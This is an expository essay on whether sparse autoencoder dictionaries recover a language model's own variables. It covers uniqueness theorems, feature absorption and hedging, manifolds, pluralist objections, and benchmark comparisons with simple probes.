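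The outcome depends on how the rule counts words, though. Suppose the tree and sidewalk appear together on 98 days out of 100 and each appears alone on one day. With the two ordinary words, the descriptions take 198 words. If the speaker adds "sidewalktree" as a third word, they take 100. Adding the third word is therefore better under a rule that penalizes every word used, and an L1 penalty has much the same effect. The theorems instead set a maximum of K words with no penalty below it, so using fewer words has no advantage when K is high enough. Among the usual encoders, TopK comes closest to this rule.

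### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

Theorem 2 covers dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom and only approximate the activations. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which atom i is active. Let T(m), the tail mass, be the sum of these shares for all atoms after the m most common. Suppose a dictionary has m units, uses at most K at a time, and has a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. Then it recovers every atom for which

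pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

where C is a constant. "Recovers" means that some unit points in nearly the same direction as the atom and is active on nearly the same texts.

Suppose five atoms are active in 90%, 70%, 35%, 4% and 1% of texts, and C is 10. With three units, the tail mass is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, so the theorem guarantees recovery of atoms active in more than 50% of texts, which are the first two. With four units, the threshold falls to 10%, so the guarantee covers the first three. As the dictionary grows, it recovers more atoms, starting with the most common.

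The proof compares the learned dictionary with one that keeps only the m most common atoms. The comparison dictionary has an error of at most K·T(m), so a near-optimal learned dictionary can't do much worse. When the tail is small, the learned dictionary must therefore reconstruct most combinations of common atoms well. The hard step is to show that it uses one fixed set of units for each combination instead of switching between many. This follows from the isometry property, which stops the best code from changing abruptly between nearby activations. An atom is then what several combinations have in common, as in Theorem 1.

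The guarantee is weak in practice. If prevalence falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed only 10 times as many atoms. C also grows extremely fast with K. For K = 8, the definitions in the proof imply a C of more than 10¹⁹⁰, so the theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary anyone could train. Peng and colleagues reply that the bound is loose. In their simulations, also with eight active atoms, SAEs recovered far more atoms than it guarantees.

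Theorem 2 assumes that each atom is sometimes active without each of the others. This fails when categories nest, since a text about dogs is also about pets. Theorem 3 covers families of a parent and two children, in which the parent is active whenever a child is. If a family is common enough compared with the tail, the dictionary has one unit that is active on nearly the same texts as the parent and one for each child.

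The directions, however, are no longer unique. For example:

2·pet + 1·dog = 3·pet + 1·(dog − pet)

Both sides use two units that are active on the same texts. The difference doesn't affect the units' labels, but it would matter to someone steering the network by adding the "dog" direction, because the version on the right also subtracts some "pet".

Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from the theory, which they tested on embedding models, networks that turn a whole text into one vector:

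- **P1:** If the training data stay the same, many of the features that a small SAE learns will also turn up in every larger one.
- **P2:** SAEs trained on different data have many matching features.
- **P3:** There are hierarchies in which sufficiently large SAEs recover both the parent and the child features.

If the theory is right, a general unit that disappears as a dictionary grows should return as it grows further. This prediction (P3) is the most surprising, because feature splitting suggests that larger dictionaries only become more fine-grained.

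### Does the postulate hold?

Peng and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the doubts are about the assumptions. An SAE returns a dictionary whether or not the network has atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might take Theorem 1's strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

One reason for doubt is that some concepts seem to lie on curves. The days of the year, for instance, can form a ring in activation space. In reply, Peng and colleagues took 12 month-related units from a large dictionary and showed that the units' activity alone can reproduce such structure. They chose the units by inspection, so their result shows that a ring is compatible with atoms but doesn't rule out other explanations. A better reply is that the postulate makes predictions that could have failed.

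The theorems' conditions are also hard to check on a finished dictionary. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark exactly is infeasible for large dictionaries. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), whether SAEs learn dictionaries with unique codes is poorly understood.

### Choosing K

Even if the postulate is true, the wrong K can produce the wrong units. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) made artificial activations from five features, with two active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. But when they started an SAE at the correct solution and gave it an L0 of 1.8, training mixed the co-occurring feature into the units for the other four.

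In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, the SAE was trained with L0 set to 5. It had a squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had 4.88. A researcher choosing between them by reconstruction error, the usual guide to quality, would have rejected the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also offer realists a way to find the right L0. Units that mix the same features point in similar directions, so the researchers measured the average similarity between all pairs of directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the true L0. In the language model Gemma-2-2b, small numbers of units best predicted known labels at the L0 identified using this measure. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. This is useful evidence, but the true directions in their main tests were at right angles, which suits the measure, and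 the labels in the Gemma test were human categories.

### Features that always occur together

If every text about food also mentioned prices, no method could use the activations to distinguish the two. Peng and colleagues make the same point about any two atoms that always occur together. If their amounts vary, the data still determine the plane that contains both directions, but several pairs of directions within that plane may fit equally well.

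The realist's best reply is to call for better data. Theorem 1 concerns every text the network could process, so a researcher can add texts that mention food without prices. Even if no possible text separated food from prices, a realist couldn't conclude that there was only one unit to find, because later layers could still respond to the two directions differently.

### Can later layers read the atoms?

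None of the theorems involves what later layers do. Two networks that are identical up to layer ten have the same atoms there, even if only one of them reads food and price separately in later layers. Peng and colleagues' embedding models can't provide evidence of such separate reading, because the vector is the network's output and no later layer reads it.

Realists can reply that later layers are at least able to read features stored this way. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish storing a feature as a direction from being able to read its amount with a single weighted sum, which a neuron in the next layer can compute. The weights that read a feature may differ from its direction. For example, the directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) overlap, but the weights (1, −0.75) give 1 for d₁ and 0 for d₃, so they read d₁ without interference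 from d₃.

Garg and colleagues prove that a constant times k² log m dimensions are enough to read m features in this way when at most k are active at once. The number of readable features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But doubling k roughly quadruples the dimensions needed, whereas it would only about double them if the reader could use any algorithm. These results show that later layers could read the features, but they might not.

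Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful dictionary method might find features that the network can't access. They preferred an SAE partly because its simple encoder resembles the network's MLP layers. But that simplicity weakens the link to the uniqueness theorems. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that SAE encoders fall short of the best possible recovery, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* argues that the usual encoder is too simple to learn the solutions the theory covers. A stronger encoder would bring the method closer to the theorems, but the next layer would be less able to compute what that encoder does.

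A realist could add that every stored feature interferes a little with the others, so training should tend to remove features that no later layer uses. This is a reason to expect some overlap between atoms and model variables, but a weak one, because an unused feature may interfere very little or be a by-product of computing something else.

The most direct reply is to test what the features do. SAE training ignores a feature's effects on the network's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check. The pheneticists left ancestry out of their classifications for a similar reason.

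## The view that the method imposes the categories

Critics of sparse dictionaries think language models fail to meet many of the conditions that the uniqueness theorems require. They accept that a network may have variables of its own, but they think the units in a dictionary mostly reflect the encoder, the sparsity rule and the statistics of the text.

### Which shapes an encoder can find

The choice of encoder limits which concepts can have a unit of their own. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the common encoders all compute a score for each unit (the weights times the activation, plus the offset) and then replace the list of scores with the nearest list that the encoder's rule allows. This second step is called a projection. A ReLU encoder allows any list without negative numbers, so the scores (2, −1, 0.5) become (2, 0, 0.5). TopK also allows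 at most k numbers above zero, so with k = 1 the same scores become (2, 0, 0).

The allowed set determines where in activation space a unit can be active. A ReLU unit is active wherever its score is above zero. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A TopK unit is active wherever its score is among the k highest. If we ignore the offsets, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves their order unchanged, so whether a TopK unit is active depends only on the activation's direction, and its region looks like a wedge that widens outward from the origin.

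A ReLU or JumpReLU unit can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK unit can do so only if the concept has its own range of angles. TopK also uses the same number of units for every input, even though some concepts vary in more ways than others.

Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points in a plane, with each cluster standing for a concept. A straight line could separate one of the outer clusters from the rest, but not a cluster nearer the origin. They scored units by F1, which combines the share of a concept's examples that activate the unit with the share of the unit's activations that fall on that concept (1 is perfect). The best ReLU and JumpReLU units scored 1 on the outer cluster and at most 0.5 on the inner one. A unit would score 0.5 if it activated on every example of the concept and on twice as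 many other examples. TopK scored about the same on both clusters, and not well on either.

In a second test, the five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU used more units for clusters with more dimensions. Hindupur and colleagues found similar problems in a small language model they trained on an artificial grammar, where TopK needed a different k for different parts of speech.

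They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that measures how far each activation is from a set of learned points. It scored 1 on both clusters in the plane and on a few image classes in a vision model, including French horns and gas pumps. But SpaDE assumes that distance separates concepts, so it too is biased toward a particular shape.

These experiments are better evidence that an encoder can miss a concept than that it can make one up. If a half-space fits a concept perfectly, the SAE has still found that concept. Hindupur and colleagues also acknowledge that the concepts in the tests never occurred together, whereas people use SAEs because they think each activation is a sum of several concepts. The F1 of 0.5 is the most useful result for the critics, because a reader could easily name a unit with that score after one concept and overlook the others.

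### Why "red square" can beat "red" and "square"

Sparsity can also merge variables that the network keeps separate. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq, who distinguished features of the activations from features of the model while at Apollo Research, illustrate this with colors and shapes. Suppose a network represents red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles, and its later layers read color and shape separately. A factored dictionary has units for "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", two of which are active for every object. A composed dictionary has a unit for each of the four combinations, only one of which is active for each object. Both have four units and can reconstruct every activation exactly, but the composed one has the lower L0, so training will favor it whatever the later layers do.

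An L1 penalty favors the composed dictionary too, for the same reason that it favored the "restaurant prices" unit, and changing λ doesn't help.

With ten colors and ten shapes, the factored dictionary needs 20 units, with two active for each object, and the composed dictionary needs 100, with one active. The loss doesn't penalize dictionary size, so the composed dictionary again has the lower loss if the SAE has enough units. Its descriptions are no more compact, though, because picking one entry out of 100 takes exactly as much information as picking one color out of ten and one shape out of ten. If the SAE has only 20 units for these objects, the composed dictionary can cover only a fifth of the combinations, and the factored one reconstructs far better. So the dictionary size that the analyst picks can determine whether a reader finds "red" or "red square".

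Something similar may happen in real dictionaries. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which Bussmann and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of a first one. The second SAE split a unit for "Einstein" into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". But the second SAE has its own sparsity prior, so this doesn't show that the network treats the parts separately.

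The example depends on color and shape having fixed strengths and on no object being both red and blue. If an object could be more or less red while remaining just as square, one direction couldn't reproduce the whole range. Peng and colleagues' richness condition excludes data with either restriction, so their theorem doesn't contradict the example. Language probably falls in between, because the strength of a concept can vary but mutually exclusive options are common. For example, a verb has one tense, and most paragraphs are in one language.

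Chughtai and Bushnaq concede that the factored dictionary is sometimes the sparser one. If three colors and three shapes are active at once, and the composed dictionary needs a unit for every pairing, it has nine active units while the factored dictionary has six. A well-tuned SAE would then learn the factored dictionary, but this wouldn't show that the network uses color and shape separately either. A network that has to recognize stop signs might respond to red octagons as a whole because that suits its later layers, even if separate units for "red" and "octagon" would give a sparser code.

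### How a general unit gets exceptions

In the color example, we had to stipulate what the network uses. The evidence on absorption, in which a specific unit activates in place of a general one, includes an experiment on the network itself.

Suppose a network has a direction p for words that begin with "a" and a direction c for words that begin with "ab", at right angles and both of length one. The activation for "apple" is p. The activation for "about" is p + c, because a word that begins with "ab" also begins with "a". An SAE can represent the two words in either of these ways:

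| | Unit 1's direction | Unit 2's direction | Active on "apple" | Active on "about" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | p | c | unit 1 | units 1 and 2 |
| With absorption | p | p + c | unit 1 | unit 2 |

Both versions reconstruct both words exactly, but absorption uses one fewer active unit for "about". The encoder can keep unit 1 inactive for "about" by using the weights p − c, which give a score of 1 for "apple" and 1 − 1 = 0 for "about".

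Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the L1 penalty in this setup whenever the child category occurs. If 20% of words begin with "a" but not "ab", and another 5% begin with "ab", absorption lowers the average penalty, before multiplying by λ, from 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 to 0.25. If every direction must have length one, the penalty falls only to about 0.27. Partial absorption also lowers the penalty, so training can move toward full absorption in small steps.

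Hierarchy between features causes absorption. In artificial data with four independent features, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), absorption appeared. A weaker form appeared even when the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time.

Chanin and colleagues then found a clear case in the language model Gemma-2-2b. One unit looked like a detector for words that start with "s", but it was inactive on "short", a word whose first letter the model could identify. A unit for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a small component along the "starts with s" direction, which the researchers had located with a linear classifier. When they asked the model for the word's first letter and set each active unit to zero in turn, the "short" unit had by far the largest effect. When they removed the "starts with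 s" component from that unit's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared.

So the network was using its first-letter information on "short", and the exception existed only in the dictionary. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Peng and colleagues predict that some lost parent features return in even larger dictionaries, but someone reading a single dictionary has no list of the exceptions.

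### Blended units

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different distortion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, study what happens when an SAE has room for only one of two correlated features. Suppose it has a single unit, 30% of activations are p, another 10% are p + c, and the rest are zero. A unit that points along p leaves an average squared error of 0.10. Tilting the unit toward c until it contains about 30% as much c as p lowers the error to 0.07, so the best unit is a blend of the two. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, because the blended unit is active on the same inputs as the pure one. When the two features are negatively correlated, the unit picks up a negative amount of the missing feature.

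To look for hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 units to trained SAEs, continued training and measured how far the old units moved along the new directions. If the old units had contained none of the new features, they should have moved no more than chance would predict. They moved most in small dictionaries, but the effect persisted even at 65,536 units. In one case, the researchers added a single unit, which came to represent stylesheet links in web pages. The old unit that lost the most of this direction represented an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

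Enlarging a dictionary reduces hedging but worsens absorption. Matryoshka training involves the same tradeoff within one dictionary. Its small inner dictionaries must reconstruct activations alone, which discourages absorption, but their small size causes hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved several benchmark scores by giving the inner dictionaries less weight, though they don't expect one setting to remove both problems for every feature.

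Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in artificial data that too low an L0 produces similar blends even when the dictionary has enough units. They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when L0 is too low. In their example, a unit for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together. In artificial data with a true L0 of 11, SAEs whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 still had many wrong units at the end, but those whose L0 started at 20 and moved down recovered.

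In the Gemma and Llama models that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, the best L0 seemed to be around 200. That is higher than in the recent Gemma and Qwen releases, although the best L0 could differ between models. A single dictionary may not have one best L0 either. At an L0 of 750, some units in a Gemma dictionary seemed to become purer and others more mixed.

Much of this evidence comes from artificial data in which the experimenters decided what the correct features were. It supports the critics' claim about dictionaries but doesn't bear on the realist's claim about networks, so a realist can accept all of it and ask for better SAEs. A bigger problem for the realist is that the errors are hard to detect from the usual scores, because absorption leaves reconstruction perfect in the worked example and hedging improves reconstruction.

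### Curves cut into pieces

The features discussed so far have each been a single direction, but some quantities, such as the time of year, may lie on a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points around a circle in a plane. Four units that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point, but if the circle has radius one, a point midway between two adjacent units needs code values that add up to 1.41. With eight evenly spaced units, the highest total for any point is 1.08, and with 24 it is 1.01. Adding units keeps lowering the L1 penalty because each one covers a shorter arc, even though the circle is not divided into parts.

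If the circle is common in the data, an SAE may go on dividing it instead of learning rarer features. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of dividing a budget of N units. They assume that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n units falls in proportion to 1/n^β. When β is larger than α, the number of features that the SAE finds grows in step with N. When β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to

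N^((1+β)/(1+α))

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, for example, a dictionary 1,000 times larger finds only about 250 times as many features. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold and all the others were single directions. A dictionary of 100 million units found 3 million features, because the other 97 million units went to the manifold.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave like this. When they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle, extra units soon stopped helping the SAEs, which didn't divide the shape into small pieces. If features in real networks vary in strength in the same way, manifolds may not use up many units.

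Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for the problem in a real model, Llama 3.1 8B. They say an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of units can reconstruct all of it, shatters it if each unit covers its own stretch, and dilutes it if many partly redundant units overlap. They trained five types of SAE and kept only those with an explained variance above 0.85. On average, the SAEs diluted the manifolds, using many more units than the manifolds have dimensions.

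Some units that responded to calendar years were active on a particular last digit, while others carried information about the decade. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from the company behind the study, gives temperature as another example. A unit labeled "Cold weather and its effects" was active at one end of the curve, and a unit for extreme heat was active at the other. Both labels are accurate, but a reader could not tell from either one that the network represents temperature as a scale.

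Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations gradually between two points on a curve, such as the averages for Wednesday and Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This suggests that position on the curve affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the network treats the curve as a single variable, because small changes to an activation usually cause small changes in the output. A realist can still reply, as Peng and colleagues do about the months, that the pieces are atoms and the curve is just what they add up to.

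Researchers may still be able to recover the curve from its pieces. Bhalla and colleagues grouped units by whether they tended to be active together or to exclude one another. The resulting groups included temperature, colors and political bias, as well as a scale of uncertainty in scientific measurements that nobody had been looking for. Grouping units by the similarity of their directions worked much less well. Bhalla and colleagues still call their method a workaround, because some units respond to a mixture of things and blur the groups.

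### Structure that the network never uses

Chughtai and Bushnaq trace these problems to the SAE's reliance on one layer at a time, and suggest a more precise version of their distinction. Features of the activations would be the parts that give the shortest description of a layer's activations. Features of the model would be the parts that give the simplest diagram of the network's causes and effects, with the fewest links between parts. Features of the activations, like the pheneticists' groups, can summarize the data very well but explain little about how the network works.

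For example, suppose a network's inputs are pairs of numbers (x, y), and all the pairs in the data happen to lie on one complicated curve. Even if the network treats x and y as unrelated, an SAE could learn units for stretches of the curve, because the curve is present in the activations.

A network's computation can also produce variation that later layers don't use. Suppose ten neurons together approximate the square of a number. The next layer uses only one weighted sum of their activations, which corresponds to a single direction in a ten-dimensional space. The activations vary in other directions too, and they don't show which direction the next layer uses. A dictionary would probably represent this variation with several units. All of them would be active on inputs that involve the calculation, so each might look meaningful even if none matched the direction the next layer uses.

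One reply is to test the units after training, which would remove some bad ones but wouldn't show that the dictionary has divided things as the network does. If a researcher changes a unit's value and the output doesn't change, the unit probably describes something like the unused curve. But a unit that only roughly lines up with a model variable will also affect the output, so it would pass the test.

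Researchers can also build some of the later computation into the training. A transcoder, for instance, learns to predict a layer's output from its input. This helps only to a limited extent, because unused structure can pass straight through a layer. If the layer only rotates the (x, y) plane, the curve stays intact, and a transcoder can describe it piece by piece just as an SAE would. As one alternative, Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest methods that start from the network's weights. They don't claim to have proved that working from activations must fail, and their examples can't show how much of a real dictionary consists of such units.

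Other researchers think the exact division matters less than the critics suppose. If the network uses "red" and the dictionary has "red square" and "red circle", someone can work out the effect of redness by studying the effects of both units. On this view, two different dictionaries can both be accurate, like two translations of the same text. The critics answer that the same argument applies to the raw neurons, which describe the activations without error. In principle, someone could work out the network's variables from the neurons by studying the later layers. A dictionary is useful largely because it should save people that work.

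The translation argument is reasonable for someone who mainly wants readable labels, but under it, the categories may be the translator's. It also suggests a way to check. If later layers read color separately from shape, changing "red square" to "blue square" should affect color-related outputs the same way as changing "red circle" to "blue circle". If the effects differ, the network is using at least some of the combinations, and "red square" may be one of its own categories.

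## The view that a network has no single set of units

Realists and critics both compare a dictionary with the network's own variables, which assumes that there is one correct list of them. Pluralists doubt this, because different parts of a network may divide the same activation into different units. Instrumentalists think the question matters less than it seems, because a dictionary can be a useful summary whether or not its units are real.

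### Animals and attributes

Lucius Bushnaq, whose work with Chughtai supplied the red-square example, gives another example supporting the pluralists. Suppose a language model has a thousand directions for animals, such as elephant, giraffe and parrot, all lying in a fifty-dimensional space. Fifty directions for attributes such as size, furriness and tail length span the same space. Each animal direction is therefore also a mixture of attribute directions.

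Some of the model's circuits (groups of connected parts that do one job) use the animal directions, for instance to look up facts about elephants. Others use the attribute directions. One of these might make allergies a more likely topic when a furry animal is in the room, and the size direction might also apply to houses and economies. Both the animals and the attributes are model variables, because later computation depends on both.

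A version with two attributes and one animal shows why one dictionary can't hold both sets of values. Let size be (1, 0), furriness (0, 1) and bear (0.8, 0.6). On a text about a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads the bear direction gets 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1, while circuits that read size and furriness get 0.8 and 0.6. If a dictionary had these three readings as its code values, the reconstruction would be

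1·bear + 0.8·size + 0.6·furriness = (1.6, 1.2)

This is twice the activation, because the bear term rebuilds all of it and so do the two attribute terms.

Halving the three code values fixes the reconstruction, but then none of them matches the value a circuit reads. The allergy circuit reads 0.6, but 0.3 of that now comes from the furriness unit and 0.3 from the bear unit. In the full example, a diagram of the model's computation would link the allergy circuit to all the animals and the elephant facts to all fifty attributes.

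An SAE would probably produce the sparsest solution, 1·bear. The furriness unit would then be inactive on a text about a bear, although the allergy circuit reads 0.6 there. The "starts with s" unit that was inactive on "short" had a similar gap. Such a dictionary would make the animal circuits look simple and the attribute circuits look messy, while a dictionary of attributes alone would do the reverse.

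Every variable in the example is a single direction with a strength, so curves do not cause the problem. The example drops only the assumption that the activation is the sum of all the model's variables. The atomic theory's postulate is a similar assumption. The theory's theorems might still identify the animals as the only sufficiently sparse dictionary, but the allergy circuit would still read furriness.

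### Are the attributes more basic?

Several people objected to Bushnaq, arguing that only the attributes are basic. But if "elephant" is just a sum of attributes, the model can't distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. By this argument, a real elephant direction would be a label that stays the same whatever the animal is like.

Another objector imagined training the model further on which animals' names score well in Scrabble. New circuits might respond to the old elephant mixture plus a high Scrabble score, while the older circuits still responded to the old mixture. The new and old circuits would then share no single elephant variable.

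Bushnaq replied that the same reasoning would make the neurons basic, since every direction is a mixture of neurons, and a diagram drawn in neurons is unreadable. He argued that a mixture belongs in the diagram if some circuit responds to that mixture in particular. He also changed the example so that the animals occupy a hundred dimensions, fifty for attributes and fifty in which each animal has a random position. He expected the same problem there, though he had not worked out the details. He agreed that the two circuits in the Scrabble case would read slightly different directions, but pointed out that further training could shift any feature in this way.

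The reply about neurons is good. The objectors are right that attributes are enough to build the activation, but some circuits in the example also read the animals. The example can't show how often real networks are like this. Bushnaq guesses, plausibly but without a measurement, that it is common, because a language model seems to consist of many circuits, with little reason for them all to use the same units.

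### The strong feature hypothesis

In *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raises a broader doubt about whether every mechanism in a network breaks down into directions with specific functions. Much SAE research assumes this, and also that each direction has one meaning people can understand. If both assumptions held, a long enough list of directions would completely describe the network, and someone could search the list for dangerous entries. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that they represent everything this way.

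One difficulty is deciding what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and a larger dictionary can always divide it further. Smith compares this to a Borges story in which a man with a perfect memory gives every number its own name, such as "the Whale", and can't see that this is the opposite of a number system.

A unit's meaning may also depend on the context in which the network uses it, and a single label for each unit would hide this. In small Pythia models, Smith found units that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses. Over a wide range of text, many of the same units seemed to have a narrower role.

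Smith's most radical argument comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that a system can have knowledge that no part of it represents. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a search through many possible continuations favored it. Some quantities, such as the relative strength of a position, can be read from parts of its network, but the reason for a particular choice may exist only in the search as a whole. Similarly, a bacterium's behavior promotes the spread of its genes although nothing inside it represents that goal. Looking for a "goal" unit in a dictionary could therefore fail even in a system that pursues a goal effectively.

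AlphaZero's search is a separate procedure that runs alongside its network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. The argument therefore shows that knowledge without a unit is possible, but not that language models have much of it. That possibility is still a problem for anyone who wants to use a catalog as a guarantee, though someone who only wants to find examples of worrying behavior does not need a complete catalog.

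### Looking for canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs find a single set of units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). Most of their experiments used eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 units, trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model.

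To test completeness, Leask and colleagues "stitched" dictionaries together by moving units from a larger one into a smaller one. If an added unit lowers the reconstruction error, it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the combined dictionary represents the same thing twice. They call such a unit a reconstruction unit, and it can replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary. Trying every combination would take too long, so they counted a unit as novel if its cosine similarity to every unit in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. This threshold predicted a unit's effect on the error fairly well.

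Compared with a dictionary of 768 units, a dictionary of 1,536 units had 657 novel ones. One was active on "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel units to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The larger dictionary's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so missing information accounts for roughly half of the difference in error.

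The reconstruction units mostly represented information that the smaller dictionary already captured, but with fewer active units. Some resembled several units in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" unit would resemble both "blue" and "square".

The second SAE that split the "Einstein" unit is a meta-SAE, which Leask and colleagues trained to test whether units are atomic. They trained it on the 49,152 directions of one GPT-2 dictionary. It had 2,304 units, about four of which were active for each direction. It split a unit for rugby into parts for sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words that start with "R". It split a unit for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

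The parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Given only the descriptions of a unit's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked that unit's description from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the units of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Leask and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries consist partly of combinations of the units in smaller ones.

These parts may be no more basic than the units they came from. *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, a shorter account of the work, acknowledges that "Albert Einstein" may sometimes be a more suitable unit than "man", and does not present the parts as the true atoms of the network's computation.

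A realist can accept most of these results. The atomic theory predicts that a small dictionary will miss rarer atoms, and the critics explain "blue square" by saying that sparsity merges variables that really are separate. The experiments are therefore good evidence that none of the dictionaries tested was canonical, but weak evidence that no canonical dictionary exists. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether one exists.

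They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits the task. When they used single units to predict known labels in eight datasets, the best size varied by dataset.

### Pluralism about species

Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about species. Biologists who study how genes spread may define a species as a population whose members interbreed, but this definition fails for organisms that reproduce asexually. Other biologists define species by ancestry or by ecological role, and the resulting groups don't always coincide. Philip Kitcher argued in *Species* (1984) that different biological questions call for different groupings. Marc Ereshefsky argued in *Eliminative Pluralism* (1992) that evolution itself produces several kinds of lineage and that "species" does not name a single kind.

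Neither position allows just any grouping, since a population either interbreeds or it doesn't. Leask and colleagues' advice about which dictionary to use is closer to Kitcher's view, because the researcher's question determines the choice of units. Bushnaq's example is closer to Ereshefsky's, because the variety would exist in the network even if nobody studied it. An experiment could therefore, in principle, show that Bushnaq is wrong about a given network, while the advice could only turn out to be unhelpful.

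### Dictionaries as useful summaries

Instrumentalists don't need to settle any of this. They resemble the pheneticists, who valued a classification for the information it held and the traits it could predict. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues, three of whom also proposed the atomic theory, argue that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if they are less useful for acting on known ones.

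For example, a researcher might want to know what makes people click on news headlines, without having a theory in advance. Peng and colleagues describe work in which Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on vectors for whole texts, selected the units that best predicted engagement, had a language model describe them, and used the descriptions as hypotheses. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than the alternatives they tried, including asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

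Detection and steering are different because someone has to specify the concept first. They can then collect examples of it and use a simpler method.

### How dictionaries did against simple methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting concepts in text and for steering a model toward them. The concepts came from the labels of public SAE units for two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each of the four layers studied. In the detection task, a method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that didn't, including hard negatives that used a related word in another sense. The score is the probability that the method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so chance is 0.5. In the steering task, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. A language model then graded each answer from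 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction, and the three grades were combined into one score.

| Method in Wu and colleagues' test | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE unit chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| SAE unit with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
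| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights on examples. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labels for the SAEs' poor results. Their explanation is convincing for detection, where using examples to choose the unit raised the score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the same change didn't improve steering.

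In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) focused on detection, using 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball. They tested whether adding classifiers built on SAE units would help someone who already had five standard methods. With plenty of data, the selection procedure chose the SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

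They expected SAEs to do better when data were scarce, unbalanced or partly mislabeled, because a classifier that uses a few meaningful units should be less likely to learn spurious patterns. On average, SAEs brought no gain in any of these conditions. When the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language, SAE classifiers often did worse than ordinary logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on such tasks.

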